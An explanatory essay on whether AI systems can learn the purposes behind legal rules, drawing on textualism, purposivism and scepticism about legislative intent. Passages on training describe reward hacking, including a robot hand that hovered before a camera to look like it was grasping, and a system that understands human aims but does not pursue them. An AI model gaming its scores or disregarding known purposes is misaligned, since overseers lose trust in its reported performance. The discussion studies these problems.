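# Whether AI systems can learn the purposes behind legal rules

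## Text, intent and purpose in legal rules

Legislatures pass statutes, which are written laws, to achieve aims such as safer roads or better schooling for disabled children. Courts, officials and ordinary people then have to work from the words. Usually, following the words achieves the aim. Sometimes it doesn't, either because the drafters did not foresee a case or because someone looked for a gap in the wording. Lawyers have argued for centuries about what a judge should do in those cases.

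The builders of language models now face a version of the same problem. These AI systems learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language, and people already use them to interpret contracts and research statutes. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys proposals for AI systems that would themselves follow the law. A system that has learned only the words of a rule will fail to identify conduct that obeys the words but defeats the aim. Scholars disagree about whether it could learn the aim as well. Some think legal materials contain many lessons about what rules are for. Others think a statute has no single purpose to learn, because it is the work of many legislators who wanted different things. Still others think judges and other interpreters construct the purpose as they go, so a system would have to learn how they do it.

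### A restaurant and its four guests

A restaurant puts up a notice saying "Dogs are forbidden" to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) uses this story, adapted from an earlier experiment on people, to compare the verdicts of language models with those of human readers. The story includes four kinds of guest.

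| Who comes in | Do the words forbid it? | Does it defeat the aim? |
|---|---|---|
| A guest with an unruly, noisy dog | Yes | Yes |
| A blind guest with a well-trained guide dog | Yes | No |
| A guest with a squawking pet parrot | No | Yes |
| A guest with no animal | No | No |

The notice's wording and purpose lead to the same result for the unruly dog and the guest with no animal, but to different results for the guide dog and the parrot. The wording excludes the guide dog, although it disturbs nobody, and admits the parrot, although it is exactly the sort of nuisance the management had in mind. Neither result means that the notice was badly drafted. "Dogs" is a rough stand-in for "noisy pets", but a waiter can enforce a rule about dogs at the door, while a rule about noise would start arguments with customers. Most legal rules make a similar trade, accepting some results that don't fit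 their purpose in order to be easier to apply.

Other rules produce the same two kinds of mismatch. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a paper on how language models respond to requests to get round rules, describes a staff member who uses an "emergency only" exit during a fire drill to get a wheelchair user out when the designated accessible route is blocked. This breaks the wording of the rule but does not harm its purpose. In another of the paper's cases, a company technically meets its duty to disclose financial risks by burying them in dense footnotes that no reasonable investor would find, which leaves investors no better informed.

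The restaurant story is easier than real law in one respect, because Nunes and colleagues tell the reader what the notice is for. A statute may contain a clause stating its purposes, but often they are partly or wholly unwritten. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) distinguishes the letter of the law, which consists of explicitly documented expectations, from its spirit, which includes expectations that people hold tacitly. So a reader of a real statute may have to find the purpose before using it.

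### Text, legislative intent and statutory purpose

The text of a statute is its enacted words, read in their context, and even its meaning can be hard to determine. *Statutory Interpretation* (Brannon, 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide for members of the US Congress, opens with a rule that law teachers have used for decades: "No vehicles in the park." The rule plainly covers a minivan. It is much less clear whether it covers a pushchair, a bicycle, an ambulance on its way to an injured visitor, or a Second World War truck that the city wants to display as a memorial, and a dictionary definition of "vehicle" will not settle the question.

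Legislative intent is what the legislators who passed a statute meant by it or wanted from it. Statutory purpose is the aim or outcome that people take the statute to serve, as distinct from what its words say. To see how the two can differ, suppose that three partners own the restaurant and all vote for the notice. One wants quiet, one is afraid of dogs, and one is worried about the health inspector. Their intent is that mixture of wishes. A customer who knows nothing about the partners might still reasonably conclude, from reading the notice and seeing the dining room, that its purpose is to keep diners undisturbed. Academics often distinguish the two words in roughly this way, but courts generally do not. Brannon notes that judges use "intent" and "purpose" interchangeably, and does the same, so it can be unclear which of the two a quoted judge means.

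### Textualism and purposivism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation* lists several leading theories of how to read legal texts. Two of them dominate how American courts read statutes, and Brannon stresses that both start from the view that Congress makes the law and a judge's job is to carry it out faithfully.

Textualists hold that courts should apply the meaning a reasonable reader would give the enacted words in context. Their main reason is constitutional, since only the words, and not legislators' unexpressed aims, went through the legislative process. They also worry that judges who look for unexpressed wishes are liable to substitute their own. They add that a statute often stops short of its apparent goal because a broader version would not have had the votes, so a judge who extends it to serve that goal undoes the compromise. Textualists interpret words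 using grammar, the rest of the statute, the wider body of law, and often the problem the drafters were addressing, but they do not let an aim override clear words. Critics answer that the method is too formalistic, that Congress legislates expecting courts to consider purpose, and that evidence of purpose can constrain judges more than the bare text does.

Purposivists hold that courts should read a statute in the way that best carries out its purpose. They argue that legislation is an attempt to solve a problem, so a judge should ask what the problem was and which reading helps to solve it. Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, the American scholars who gave the theory its classic form in the mid-twentieth century, told judges to presume a legislature of "reasonable men pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably", unless the text unmistakably shows otherwise. Their modern followers ask what a reasonable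 legislator would have been trying to achieve (the objective purpose), regardless of what the actual legislators privately thought. They are also more willing than textualists to consult legislative history, such as committee reports, debates, drafts and rejected amendments. Critics reply that a body of several hundred people may have had no shared intention, that the records are often contradictory, and that a flexible idea of purpose allows judges to ignore the text and reach the result they prefer.

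Brannon uses the 2006 Supreme Court case *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy* to show how the choice between text and purpose can affect the outcome. The parents of a disabled child had won a suit against their school district. The statute allowed a court to award them "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs", and they also asked for the fees of an expert who had helped them. Justice Alito, writing for the majority, began with the text, found no hint of expert fees there, and held that neither the statute's goals nor its legislative history could change unambiguous words. Justice Breyer argued in dissent that Congress had indicated in the legislative history that it meant to include such fees, and that paying them served the statute's basic purpose of guaranteeing disabled children a good public education. He granted that his reading was "linguistically the less natural"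 but thought it "legislatively the more likely".

Justice Breyer still started from the word "costs", and Justice Alito still addressed the arguments from purpose. This is typical, and some scholars doubt that textualists and purposivists still disagree about much. Manning (2006), in *What Divides Textualists from Purposivists?*, defends textualism and argues that the two sides still differ over which kind of context gets priority. Textualists give priority to evidence about how a reasonable person uses words, while purposivists give it to evidence about how a reasonable person solves problems.

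A purposivist would readily let the guide dog into the restaurant. A textualist might too, if a disability statute guaranteed access for guide dogs. Most modern purposivists treat the text as an outer limit, and Hart and Sacks themselves warned judges against giving words a meaning "they will not bear". "Dogs" cannot mean "parrots", so the parrot's owner probably wins under both theories, even though the parrot disturbs the customers. An AI system could therefore be good at recognising that conduct defeats a rule's purpose but bad at predicting whether a court will stop it, or the reverse.

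### Evasion, planning and abuse

Tax lawyers distinguish three ways of dealing with an unwelcome rule, two of which are evasion and legitimate planning. Evasion means breaking the rule, usually with some concealment. For example, a guest smuggles in a dog despite a no-dogs rule, or a shopkeeper leaves cash sales off his tax return. Legitimate planning means taking advantage of a choice that the rule leaves open and that is compatible with its purpose. For example, the guest leaves the dog at home, or a worker pays more into a pension because the legislature taxes pension savings lightly to encourage them.

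An abusive strategy complies with a rule's words but defeats its purpose. Suppose a statute lets firms deduct their losses so that one bad year does not bankrupt a sound business, but does not mention sales between related companies. A firm sells a building at a loss to a company it controls, keeps using the building as before, and claims the deduction. Every entry on its tax return is accurate, but the firm has lost nothing in any sense the drafters would have cared about.

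A careful reader with the facts and the text can usually detect evasion. Planning and abuse both comply with the text, so the reader also needs some idea of what the deduction is for to distinguish the pension from the building. This is the practical reason for wanting an AI system to learn purposes. A tax authority could use such a system to find abusive schemes, and a tax adviser could use one to avoid them or to invent more effective ones.

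### How developers train a language model

Training usually begins with text. An algorithm feeds the model a passage, and the model assigns a probability to each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. The algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to raise the probability of the one that did come next. It repeats this over an enormous collection of writing. According to Kolt and colleagues, these collections contain extensive case law, legislation, patents and legal treatises. Nobody labels the purposes in them, but many legal sentences resemble "Congress enacted this provision in order to", and a model that has learned what such provisions tend to be for will predict the endings better than one that has not. A model may also predict some endings by memorising stock phrases, so good answers to familiar questions are weak evidence that it has learned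 the purposes.

Developers then refine the model, largely through reinforcement learning. The model produces answers or carries out tasks, something scores the results, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The scorer may be a person, a second AI model working from the developer's written specification, or an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. The developer's reasons for scoring one answer above another reach the model only through the pattern of scores, and a score, like a notice on a restaurant door, can fail to match what its author wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way the score's designers did not want.

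### What "learning a purpose" can mean

A claim that a model has learned the purpose of a rule may mean that the model can state the purpose, for example by answering that a restaurant forbids dogs because noisy pets disturb diners. It may instead mean that the model can apply the purpose to new cases, and work out that a parrot would defeat the aim of a "no dogs" notice but a guide dog would not. Or it may mean that the purpose governs what the model does. Suppose an AI agent that books tables has read the notice and has an incentive to please a customer who wants to bring a parrot to dinner. If the purpose governs its conduct, the agent will ring the restaurant and ask, or at least mention the parrot when booking.

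People often have one of these abilities without another. *Blind Refusal* describes a driver who speeds through a school zone because he is late for work, though he knows the rule is just. He could state its purpose and apply it correctly to any other driver, but he still breaks it. Many people also apply rules sensibly without being able to say what the rules are for, and Nunes and colleagues warn that both humans and language models are unreliable when they report on how their own minds or mechanisms work. A model's fluent explanation of a rule is therefore poor evidence of how it will decide a case under that rule. Good conduct is also ambiguous evidence, because an agent that never books a table for anyone with a pet will never defeat the notice's purpose but may have learned only caution.

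Applying a rule's purpose, finding that purpose and being governed by it need separate tests. Nunes and colleagues gave their models the notice and its purpose, described a guest, and asked how far they agreed that the guest had broken the rule. This tests whether a model can apply a purpose. It does not test whether the model can find one, because the researchers supplied it, or whether the purpose governs the model's own conduct, because the guest was always somebody else and the model had nothing to gain from the verdict. Evaluations of AI systems in law have a similar gap more generally. Kolt and colleagues report that they concentrate on how well the systems carry out legal tasks and rarely measure whether the systems comply with the law when they act.

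## The view that legal materials can teach a model what rules are for

Judges, regulators and lawyers have spent centuries working out what people wanted when they gave incomplete instructions, and they wrote much of it down. Some scholars think an AI system could learn from that record. Nay (2023), a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, makes the case at length in *Law Informs Code*. He treats law as information about what people want and how they tell one another, whereas most research on AI and law is about enforcing the law on AI or using AI to help lawyers. Nay writes about human goals in general, not statutory purpose, but his argument covers both if it succeeds, because a model that could work out goals from incomplete instructions as lawyers do could also work out what statutes are for.

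### Instructions that run out

Nay begins with the gap between a training score and what the designers wanted. He thinks this gap can never be fully closed, because nobody can write a score that covers every action in every situation, and a system trains on only a small sample of the situations it will later meet. In one of his examples, researchers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball, with a person judging its attempts through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. The fault seems easy to fix in hindsight, but experienced researchers did not foresee it, even in a tightly controlled setting. Nay also cites evidence that more capable systems can exploit such gaps more, earning higher scores while doing worse at the real task.

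More exact rules do not remove the difficulty. Nay describes an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce simple speed limits, which are about as exact as legal rules get. When the experimenters ran the programs on the same driving data, the number and type of citations varied significantly.

Like the developers, legislators cannot foresee every case that will fall under a statute, and parties to a contract cannot foresee everything that may happen between them. Lawyers cope partly by using standards, which are broad requirements such as "drive reasonably", alongside rules such as "do not drive more than 60 miles per hour". A driver who keeps to the 60 limit may get a dying passenger to hospital too late, while the standard allows for the emergency. The standard works because courts, regulators and drivers have developed a shared sense of what "reasonable" means by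 applying it to many situations.

Standards are hard for people to follow because, for example, a driver cannot be sure what a court will later call reasonable. Nay expects that teaching an AI model a standard will take a great deal of data and testing, but that the model can then easily apply it to situations that nobody listed.

The training data would come from records of how legal rules have been applied. Statutes alone can mislead. Nay quotes the legal scholar Daniel Gervais's example of *Carlsbad Technology v. HIF Bio*, in which the Supreme Court followed an interpretation that Gervais calls the exact opposite of the statute's text. Lower courts must follow the Supreme Court, so a model trained only on statutes would get that law wrong.

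Fiduciary law, which requires people such as trustees and investment advisers to put their clients' interests before their own, suggests how a model might learn a rule's purpose from legal materials. Unless the two agree otherwise, any gain an adviser makes through the relationship belongs to the client. On its own, this rule only determines who keeps the money, but Nay, drawing on the legal scholar Robert Sitkoff, explains that an adviser who cannot keep a secret profit has a reason to disclose the opportunity and ask for consent. A model trained on enough of these cases and explanations might learn that the rule serves to encourage disclosure. It could then recognize what is wrong when an adviser gets a client to sign a form she knows he has not read.

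### A large public record with a court at the end of it

Nay prefers law to other writing that records what people want, partly for practical reasons. American constitutions, statutes, regulations and court opinions are widely available, often in bulk and in formats that software can read, though most contracts are not. Nay built a system that turns court opinions into training examples, each with a situation, an action and the court's view of the action. In one, a bank adds six expensive, poorly performing funds from a company it has bought to its employees' retirement plan, and the label is "negative". The label leaves out the judge's reasons, which would contain any explanation of the purpose of the bank's duty. Nay also proposes that lawyers, of whom the United States has more than 1.3 million, score models' answers during training, which could restore some of the reasoning.

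He cites some early evidence that models learn legal norms from legal text. Henderson and colleagues trained a model on the Pile of Law, a 256-gigabyte collection of legal documents, and tested whether it would choose the pseudonym "Jane Doe" where one belonged. In true pseudonym cases it ranked the name about three points higher than a standard model did. It also favoured the name slightly overall, but the advantage remained after a correction for that. The model had learned something about when courts conceal a person's identity, though it may or may not have learned that they do so to protect people.

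A companion paper by Nay and James Daily on aligning AI through public policy points to another possible test, which is whether a model can identify the legislation relevant to a given company. Knowing whom a law affects is a fairly small part of knowing what it is for.

Nay also relies on the law's authority. Developers could take their picture of human values from surveys, volunteers' labels on ethical dilemmas, or their own beliefs, but nobody has the standing to settle disagreements between those sources, whereas courts can settle legal questions. Nay thinks this would hold even for systems that reason better than any lawyer, because judges already decide technical disputes without mastering the science. He also argues that democratic lawmaking gathers people's preferences, combines them and revises the result, which no survey does. He wants only humans to make law because, if AI systems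 wrote the statutes and opinions, the legal record would no longer be evidence of what people want.

### Silent law and unjust law

Critics answer that law reflects human values poorly. It differs from country to country, has often been cruel, and does not regulate most of ordinary decency, so telling a lie or making a child cry is usually legal. A capable system could also learn about people from novels, history and direct observation, so it is not obvious that law deserves a special place.

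Nay accepts that law partly reflects who has held political power, that many past decisions record prejudice, and that AI systems will also need ethics where the law is prejudiced or doesn't cover a case. He still argues that law is the most legitimate summary of a society's values that anyone has, and that the alternatives lack a process that the losing side accepts. Kolt and colleagues similarly call compliance with law a "lower bound" that other approaches should complement.

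Their answer works better for legal compliance in general than for learning purposes. Many southern American states once required voters to pass literacy tests, which were worded to apply to everyone but were meant to stop Black citizens from voting. An official who applied those laws literally would have done harm, but one who carried out their purpose would have done more, by passing illiterate white applicants and failing educated Black ones, as many registrars did. So a system that learns purposes also needs a way to judge them, which has to come partly from outside the statute. Learning purposes is still useful here, because a system has to identify the aim of a literacy test before it can object to that aim.

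### Judges, models and methods of interpretation

Nay uses law mainly as a source of lessons. Caputo, in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), goes further and argues that judging and AI alignment (making AI systems act on human values) have the same structure. A judge with a new case reads the statute and then the precedents, earlier decisions that guide or bind later ones. She finds the pattern in them, extends it to the new facts, and publishes reasons that later judges will use. A language model likewise extends the patterns in its training data to a new prompt.

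Sometimes the precedents support more than one pattern. Caputo cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's discussion of *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, an English case about a mother who suffered shock after seeing her injured family in hospital. Earlier courts had compensated people who were at the scene of an accident or reached it soon afterwards. Those decisions fitted both a principle limited to people at or near the scene and a broader one covering anyone whose shock was foreseeable. A judge then chooses by considering justice, policy or principle. AI developers face a similar choice when the most probable output is not the one they want, as when a user asks for a recipe for anthrax. Caputo thinks each field can learn from how the other handles this choice.

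The parallel between precedent and training data is inexact in one respect. As Caputo notes, a system of precedent sometimes obliges judges to follow decisions they disagree with. Training data only makes some outputs more likely, and an overruled opinion can influence a model alongside the one that overruled it.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues turn the idea into a research programme with three parts. Developers could aim for AI systems that follow legal rules, so that one selling a product avoids fraud as a human seller must, whether or not fraud law applies to AI. They could use legal concepts as a blueprint for building trust and cooperation between AI systems and people. And they could teach AI systems to use lawyers' methods of interpretation when instructions, legal or not, do not settle a case. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models on a written "constitution" of principles,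 and such documents can be as ambiguous as statutes.

For this last part the survey covers several methods without choosing between them:

- Reasoning by analogy from decided cases, which has already inspired researchers to build collections of past decisions to guide AI systems.
- The textualist's canons, which are conventions for reading statutes. One of them tells a reader to interpret "other vehicles" in "cars, lorries and other vehicles" in the light of the items before it, so the phrase probably leaves out pushchairs.
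- Purposivist and related theories, which draw on general principles such as justice and fairness.

Kolt and colleagues think AI systems cannot yet do the reasoning that purposivist methods need, but expect that they may eventually contribute to it. But reasoning from justice is a demanding form of purposivism. Working out why a legislature let firms deduct their losses is easier, and a model might be able to do that long before it could be trusted to reason about fairness.

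The survey is deliberately neutral so that people with different legal theories can support the programme. Its table of design decisions lists the interpretive method as something to select, with textualism and purposivism among the options. But the selection changes the results. In *Arlington*, a system built on Justice Alito's method would have refused the fees that one built on Justice Breyer's would have awarded, and either result could be defended as following the law. If a company makes that selection privately, its system loses some of the democratic authority that made law attractive.

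### Knowing a purpose and caring about it

Some AI safety researchers think that teaching models law addresses the wrong problem. They expect any highly capable system to understand human law from its general training, so teaching it more law would hardly reduce the danger. They fear a system that understands what people want but isn't motivated to do it.

Defenders reply that many published arguments about AI risk do depend on the difficulty of specifying what people want, and that the robot hand is a small example of this difficulty. They add that AI systems will not fully learn to understand law without help, because much of what lawyers know about applying standards has never been written down, and that someone will still have to check what a system has learned. Nay wants developers to show that a system understands the relevant law before it acts in the world. He points out that simulating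 millions of test cases costs far less than certifying human professionals.

None of this shows that a system will act on what it knows, and Nay does not claim that it does. He distinguishes "outer alignment", giving a system the right objective, from "inner alignment", getting it to pursue that objective reliably. He compares them to a fiduciary's duties of care and loyalty, but his article is mainly about objectives. The comparison helps his critics, since dishonest trustees usually understand the duty of loyalty and breach it anyway.

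How much the objection matters depends on what the system is used for. A tax inspector's software mostly needs to understand what the rules are for. An AI agent that files returns by itself must also refrain from designing tax avoidance schemes, and the only way to tell whether it will is to observe how it behaves when it is acting for a reward.

### What has to be true for the view to work

The view assumes that statutes have purposes for a model to find. Caputo quotes the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who thought that lawmakers suffer from "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". The restaurant's management may want both to keep the room quiet and to welcome blind guests, and may never have considered which matters more when a guide dog barks all evening. In that case, a model cannot learn the answer from the management's intentions.

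Even when a rule has a purpose, a model can learn it from legal materials only if they show it. Court opinions cover only the disputes that people chose to litigate, which are not a fair sample of how a law works, and an opinion's account of a statute's purpose may be the judge's own. *Carlsbad*, for example, is excellent evidence of what lower courts must do but much weaker evidence of what Congress wanted.

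Finally, a model has to learn the purpose of a rule and not something that accompanies it. Nay himself warns that AI models often score well on tests by using accidental cues in the data, and that their performance drops sharply when researchers remove those cues. For example, if most of the abusive tax schemes in a model's training data involve offshore companies, the model could learn to condemn all offshore companies. It would appear to understand the tax code, but it would wrongly condemn an honest exporter with a subsidiary in Singapore.

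## The view that a statute has no single purpose

A model can learn a statute's purpose only if the statute has one. Sceptics have raised different doubts about statutory purpose for about a century. Some think a legislature cannot have an intention because it is made up of many people. Others think it might have one but that nobody can find out what it was. Still others think a judge may know what the legislators wanted but should refuse to act on it if the words of the statute don't go that far.

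### An insulation subsidy

Suppose a legislature of 100 members passes, by 60 votes to 40, a law that pays households to insulate their homes. Of the 60 supporters, 25 want lower carbon emissions, 20 want lower heating bills and 15 want work for builders. The law leaves out rented homes because ten of the supporters object to spending public money on landlords' property. If the bill had included rented homes, those ten would have voted against it, and it would have failed in a 50–50 tie.

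No aim has a majority here. The most popular one, cutting emissions, has 25 supporters, a quarter of the chamber and fewer than half of those who voted for the law. Anyone who calls it the law's purpose is treating a minority's aim as the aim of the whole legislature.

Now a landlord with a draughty building applies for the money and asks a court to read the law generously to serve its purpose. His argument works whichever purpose the judge chooses, since insulating rented homes would cut emissions, lower bills and employ builders. But a judge who accepts it enforces a law that would have lost the vote. The supporters' aims explain why the subsidy exists but not its limits, which are there because of the ten votes.

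Jorgensen and Shepsle (1994), in *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project*, describe some statutory terms as concessions. Most statutes are packages in which one faction accepts a clause it dislikes to win another faction's support for the rest. A court that later extends the clause enlarges the concession, and beyond some point part of the coalition would have refused the whole package.

Sometimes legislators reach no compromise. In one of Jorgensen and Shepsle's examples, a faction insists on unqualified protection of the nation's air, and its partners insist on allowing some worsening in unspoilt areas. Neither side can give way, so they write both positions into the statute and leave the courts to deal with the conflict, or they leave the question out altogether. Jorgensen and Shepsle compare writing in both positions to preferring an even chance of $100 to a certain $50. Three scholars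 had advised judges to read a statute as the preferences of one imaginary person who embodies the compromise. Jorgensen and Shepsle reply that no single person would contradict herself on purpose in this way, and that a judge who fills a deliberate gap overrides the legislators' choice. They concede that most contradictions and gaps may be mistakes or matters nobody thought worth fixing.

### Whether a legislature can intend anything

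Max Radin, an American law professor, made the classic sceptical argument in his article "Statutory Interpretation" (1930). Radin noted that two or three people draft a statute, many members vote against it, and those who vote for it often have different ideas of what it will do. He thought it extremely unlikely that several hundred people would all have the same situations in mind, so it made no sense to him to speak of what the legislature as a whole intended.

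The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle reached a similar conclusion in *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992), where he called legislative intent "an internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression". He relied partly on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about rules, such as majority voting, that combine individuals' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible combination of individual rankings. The conditions include that no single person dictates the result and that the group's ranking is consistent, so that a group that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.

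Majority voting can fail the test of consistency. Suppose 99 legislators in three equal blocs are deciding how to spend an energy budget.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (33 members) | Insulation | New boilers | Cash for bills |
| B (33 members) | New boilers | Cash for bills | Insulation |
| C (33 members) | Cash for bills | Insulation | New boilers |

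Insulation beats boilers with the votes of A and C, boilers beat cash with the votes of A and B, and cash beats insulation with the votes of B and C, each time by 66 to 33. If the chair holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. A chair who prefers insulation can therefore get an insulation law passed even though two thirds of the members prefer cash. An interpreter who concluded that this legislature wanted insulation most would be mistaking the chair's preference for the legislature's.

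Lupia and McCubbins (2005) argue in *Lost in Translation* that sceptics have read too much into these results. Arrow showed that every voting rule breaks down for at least one combination of rankings, but not how often this happens. Three voters can rank three options in 216 different combinations, and majority voting cycles in only 12 of them. The cycling models also assume that legislators know exactly what each option will do and can hold another vote without spending time or effort. Shepsle himself had argued earlier that committees and procedural rules stop the cycling. The political scientist William Riker objected that groups choose their rules too, so the losers would fight over the rules instead. Lupia and McCubbins answer that nobody chooses the limits on human time, energy and knowledge, and that these limits can keep a decision in place even without committees.

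They succeed against the argument from Arrow's theorem, but Radin's argument does not depend on that theorem. The insulation subsidy involves no cycle. All 60 supporters prefer the law to no law, but they want three different things from it.

Richard Ekins, a legal philosopher at Oxford, answers Radin more directly in his book *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012). He denies that a legislature's intention is the sum of its members' private hopes. As Law & Liberty's *Who's Afraid of Legislative Intent?* explains, he builds on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together. Two people might carry a wardrobe upstairs for different reasons, one because it is hers and the other because she is paying him. They still share an intention to get it upstairs. Each intends that they carry it together, partly because the other does, and each adjusts to the other's movements.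 Ekins thinks legislators share a standing project of legislating in the same way, and that new members take it up when they join. Each bill is a plan within that project, so on his account the 60 supporters jointly intend to pay for insulation in homes that people own and live in.

The comparison is weaker for larger groups. *The Normative Construction of Legislative Intent* objects that philosophers designed such theories for small groups, and that a legislature is unlikely to meet their conditions. People carrying a wardrobe watch each other closely, but a legislator may vote for a 900-page bill that she has not read. *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* gives a less philosophical reply. It argues that groups such as Congress plainly do make decisions, and that searching for intent means using evidence of a decision's context to find out what it meant, not guessing about imaginary minds.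 The book calls the opposite view "cheap intent skepticism".

Ekins seems to refute the claim that legislatures cannot intend anything. But the intention he finds is to carry out the plan in the bill, and that plan leaves out rented homes, so his theory does not help the landlord. He also says legislators share the aim of making law for the common good, but that aim is too general to settle who gets an insulation grant.

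If Radin is right, a developer who trains a model to output "the purpose" of each statute has no fact to train it towards. The correct answers would have to come from court opinions or hired lawyers, and the model would learn to predict what judges and lawyers say. This could still help an advocate predict how a judge is likely to describe a statute, but a high score would show only agreement with the people who wrote the answers. If their answers split in the same proportions as the 60 supporters, a model that must give one answer would learn to say "emissions" and leave out the other two aims. The developer could instead train it to list all the aims and roughly how much support each had.

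### Whether anyone could find out

Textualists have called the search for legislative intent a wild-goose chase, and Manning (2015) points out that most of their rivals also doubt that it can succeed. Legal realists, pragmatists, followers of Dworkin, and the purposivist school of Hart and Sacks do not expect to discover what Congress actually decided about the disputed question in a hard case. This doubt helps explain why Hart and Sacks told judges to presume that the legislature was reasonable instead of investigating what it actually decided.

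An outsider can learn little from the voting record on the insulation subsidy. It contains a single result, 60 to 40, and no vote on a version that covered rented homes. Jorgensen and Shepsle note that legislators rarely vote on a large bill with one part removed, so the record shows that a majority accepted the package, but often not whether a majority supported any particular part. Votes can also mislead, since a member may support an amendment because he hopes it will defeat the bill, and if the bill passes anyway, a reader may mistake him for a supporter. Speeches can mislead too, because a legislator who is about to retire has little to lose by misdescribing the deal.

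Some questions about a legislature's purpose have no answer. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, calls this the "no mind" problem, in which probably nobody in the legislature considered the point. For example, if a woman who lives on a canal boat applies for the insulation money, it may be that no member thought about boats.

Easterbrook (1994), a federal appeals judge and leading textualist, adds that judges have little time for each case and hear in the debates what they "prefer to hear". He offers these weaknesses as reasons to use the record cautiously, not to ban its use.

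A language model does not share all of these weaknesses, since it can process years of debates quickly and has no other cases waiting. But reading more will not recover an unwritten bargain, and a model may have leanings of its own from its training. The developer also has no reliable set of correct answers to score it against. If the scorers prefer confident, well-written answers, the training will reward confident guessing. They would do better to reward the model for giving its confidence level and for indicating when a question probably never came up. They could check some of its answers against statutes whose negotiators later described the bargaining in memoirs or private papers, although negotiators' memories are partial too.

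### Whether a known aim should override the words

Easterbrook thinks judges should not extend a statute to match the legislators' wishes, even when those wishes are perfectly clear. He first set out his reasons in "Statutes' Domains" (1983), which scholars widely regard as a foundation of textualism, according to the later essay *Statutes' Domains and Judges' Prerogatives*. Easterbrook asked when a court should interpret a statute and when it should hold that the statute does not apply at all. The difference matters even to a litigant who loses under the statute either way, because if the statute does not apply, some other law may decide the case, or the matter is left to private agreement. For example, a landlord who cannot use the insulation law may still have a claim under a city's housing scheme.

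Easterbrook proposed that courts should apply a statute only to the matters that the legislators foresaw and expressly settled, unless it clearly gives courts the power to develop the law themselves. He doubted that judges should fill gaps even if they knew for certain how the legislators would have filled them. A legislature has a limited term and limited time, and whatever it leaves undone falls to the next one, which voters may have chosen for different reasons.

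Easterbrook's *Judges as Honest Agents* finds the same view in a 1991 Supreme Court decision, *West Virginia University Hospitals v. Casey*. As in *Arlington*, the winner of a lawsuit wanted the loser to pay for its experts as well as its lawyers, and was confident that Congress would have agreed if asked. The paper stresses that the justices said judges have no authority to decide cases by making such predictions, and did not say that this prediction was a bad one.

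The US Supreme Court gave a related reason in *Rodriguez v. United States* (1987), writing that "no legislation pursues its purposes at all costs" and that deciding what to sacrifice for an aim is the essence of legislating. Police had arrested Gloria Rodriguez for selling heroin while she was on release after an arrest for selling cocaine. A 1984 statute required at least two extra years in prison for anyone who committed a serious crime while on release, but the sentencing judge used a power under an older statute to suspend the extra term and give her probation. An appeals court held that the 1984 statute had removed this power, partly because Congress had wanted to reduce crime by people on release and to narrow judges' discretion in sentencing. The Supreme Court reversed, also noting that Congress had expressly excluded the probation power in other provisions but not in this one.

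This argument would hold even if one person made all the laws. A restaurant's sole owner may ban dogs to keep the room quiet but still welcome crying babies because she wants families to eat there. Her aim in banning dogs is clear, but a waiter who turned babies away to keep the room quiet would be misreading her. *Rodriguez* also does not support Radin, since the justices consulted committee reports and wrote freely about what Congress intended.

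Bargaining makes it still more likely that a statute will stop short of fully achieving a purpose, as textualists such as Manning point out. Easterbrook similarly worries about judges who turn a precise rule into a broad standard, because one side may have demanded the precision in exchange for its votes. A court that replaced "no rented homes" with "no unsuitable homes" would take the precise rule away from the ten members who had insisted on it.

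However, a judge who wants to respect a legislative bargain has to know that there was one. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, the American health insurance law, subsidised insurance bought on an exchange "established by the State", and many states had left the federal government to run their exchanges. Selby's *Must Courts Respect Hidden Legislative Bargains* describes how a federal appeals court in Washington followed the literal words and denied subsidies on the federal exchanges, because legislating "often entails compromises that courts must respect". Six Supreme Court justices disagreed, concluding from the law's structure and context that Congress meant to subsidise insurance on both kinds of exchange. A phrase that looks like a negotiated limit may just be clumsy drafting, and a court that treats it as a compromise then defeats what Congress intended.

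If Easterbrook is right, a model could identify the correct purpose of every statute and still give bad legal advice. A model trained to follow purposes would classify the landlord as eligible if it were told that the insulation law aims to cut emissions. It needs to learn a statute's limits as well as its aim, and its developers should score its account of the purpose separately from its answer in the case.

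Even if courts ignored a statute's purpose, interpreting it would still require judgment. *The Absence of Method in Statutory Interpretation* (Easterbrook, 2017) notes that the leading textualist handbook lists 57 approved canons and repeatedly warns that a particular canon is not decisive and that context matters. Easterbrook saw nothing in the handbook that would let an expert system, which follows rules written by programmers, replace judges. Language models learn from examples and do not need such rules, but they would still have to learn which canon to prefer when two conflict.

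### Laws with an obvious aim

Many statutes have a plain central aim, whatever else their supporters wanted. In *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892), which Open Casebook's *Interpretive Theories* reprints, the Supreme Court cited two old examples. A law of Bologna punished "whoever drew blood in the streets", and commentators agreed that it did not cover a surgeon who opened the vein of a man who had collapsed there. The law was clearly about violence, and we can see that without knowing how its makers voted. An English statute made it a serious crime to break out of prison, but it did not cover a prisoner who fled a burning jail, since nobody should hang for refusing to "stay to be burnt".

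The dispute in *Holy Trinity* was harder. A New York church had hired an English clergyman, although an 1885 statute banned bringing in foreigners under contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". The Court found, convincingly enough, that Congress had wanted to stop employers from importing cheap manual workers, and it ruled for the church. But the statute expressly exempted actors, artists, lecturers, singers and domestic servants, but not clergymen. A sceptic can accept the Court's account of the aim and still argue that Congress had already chosen the exceptions.

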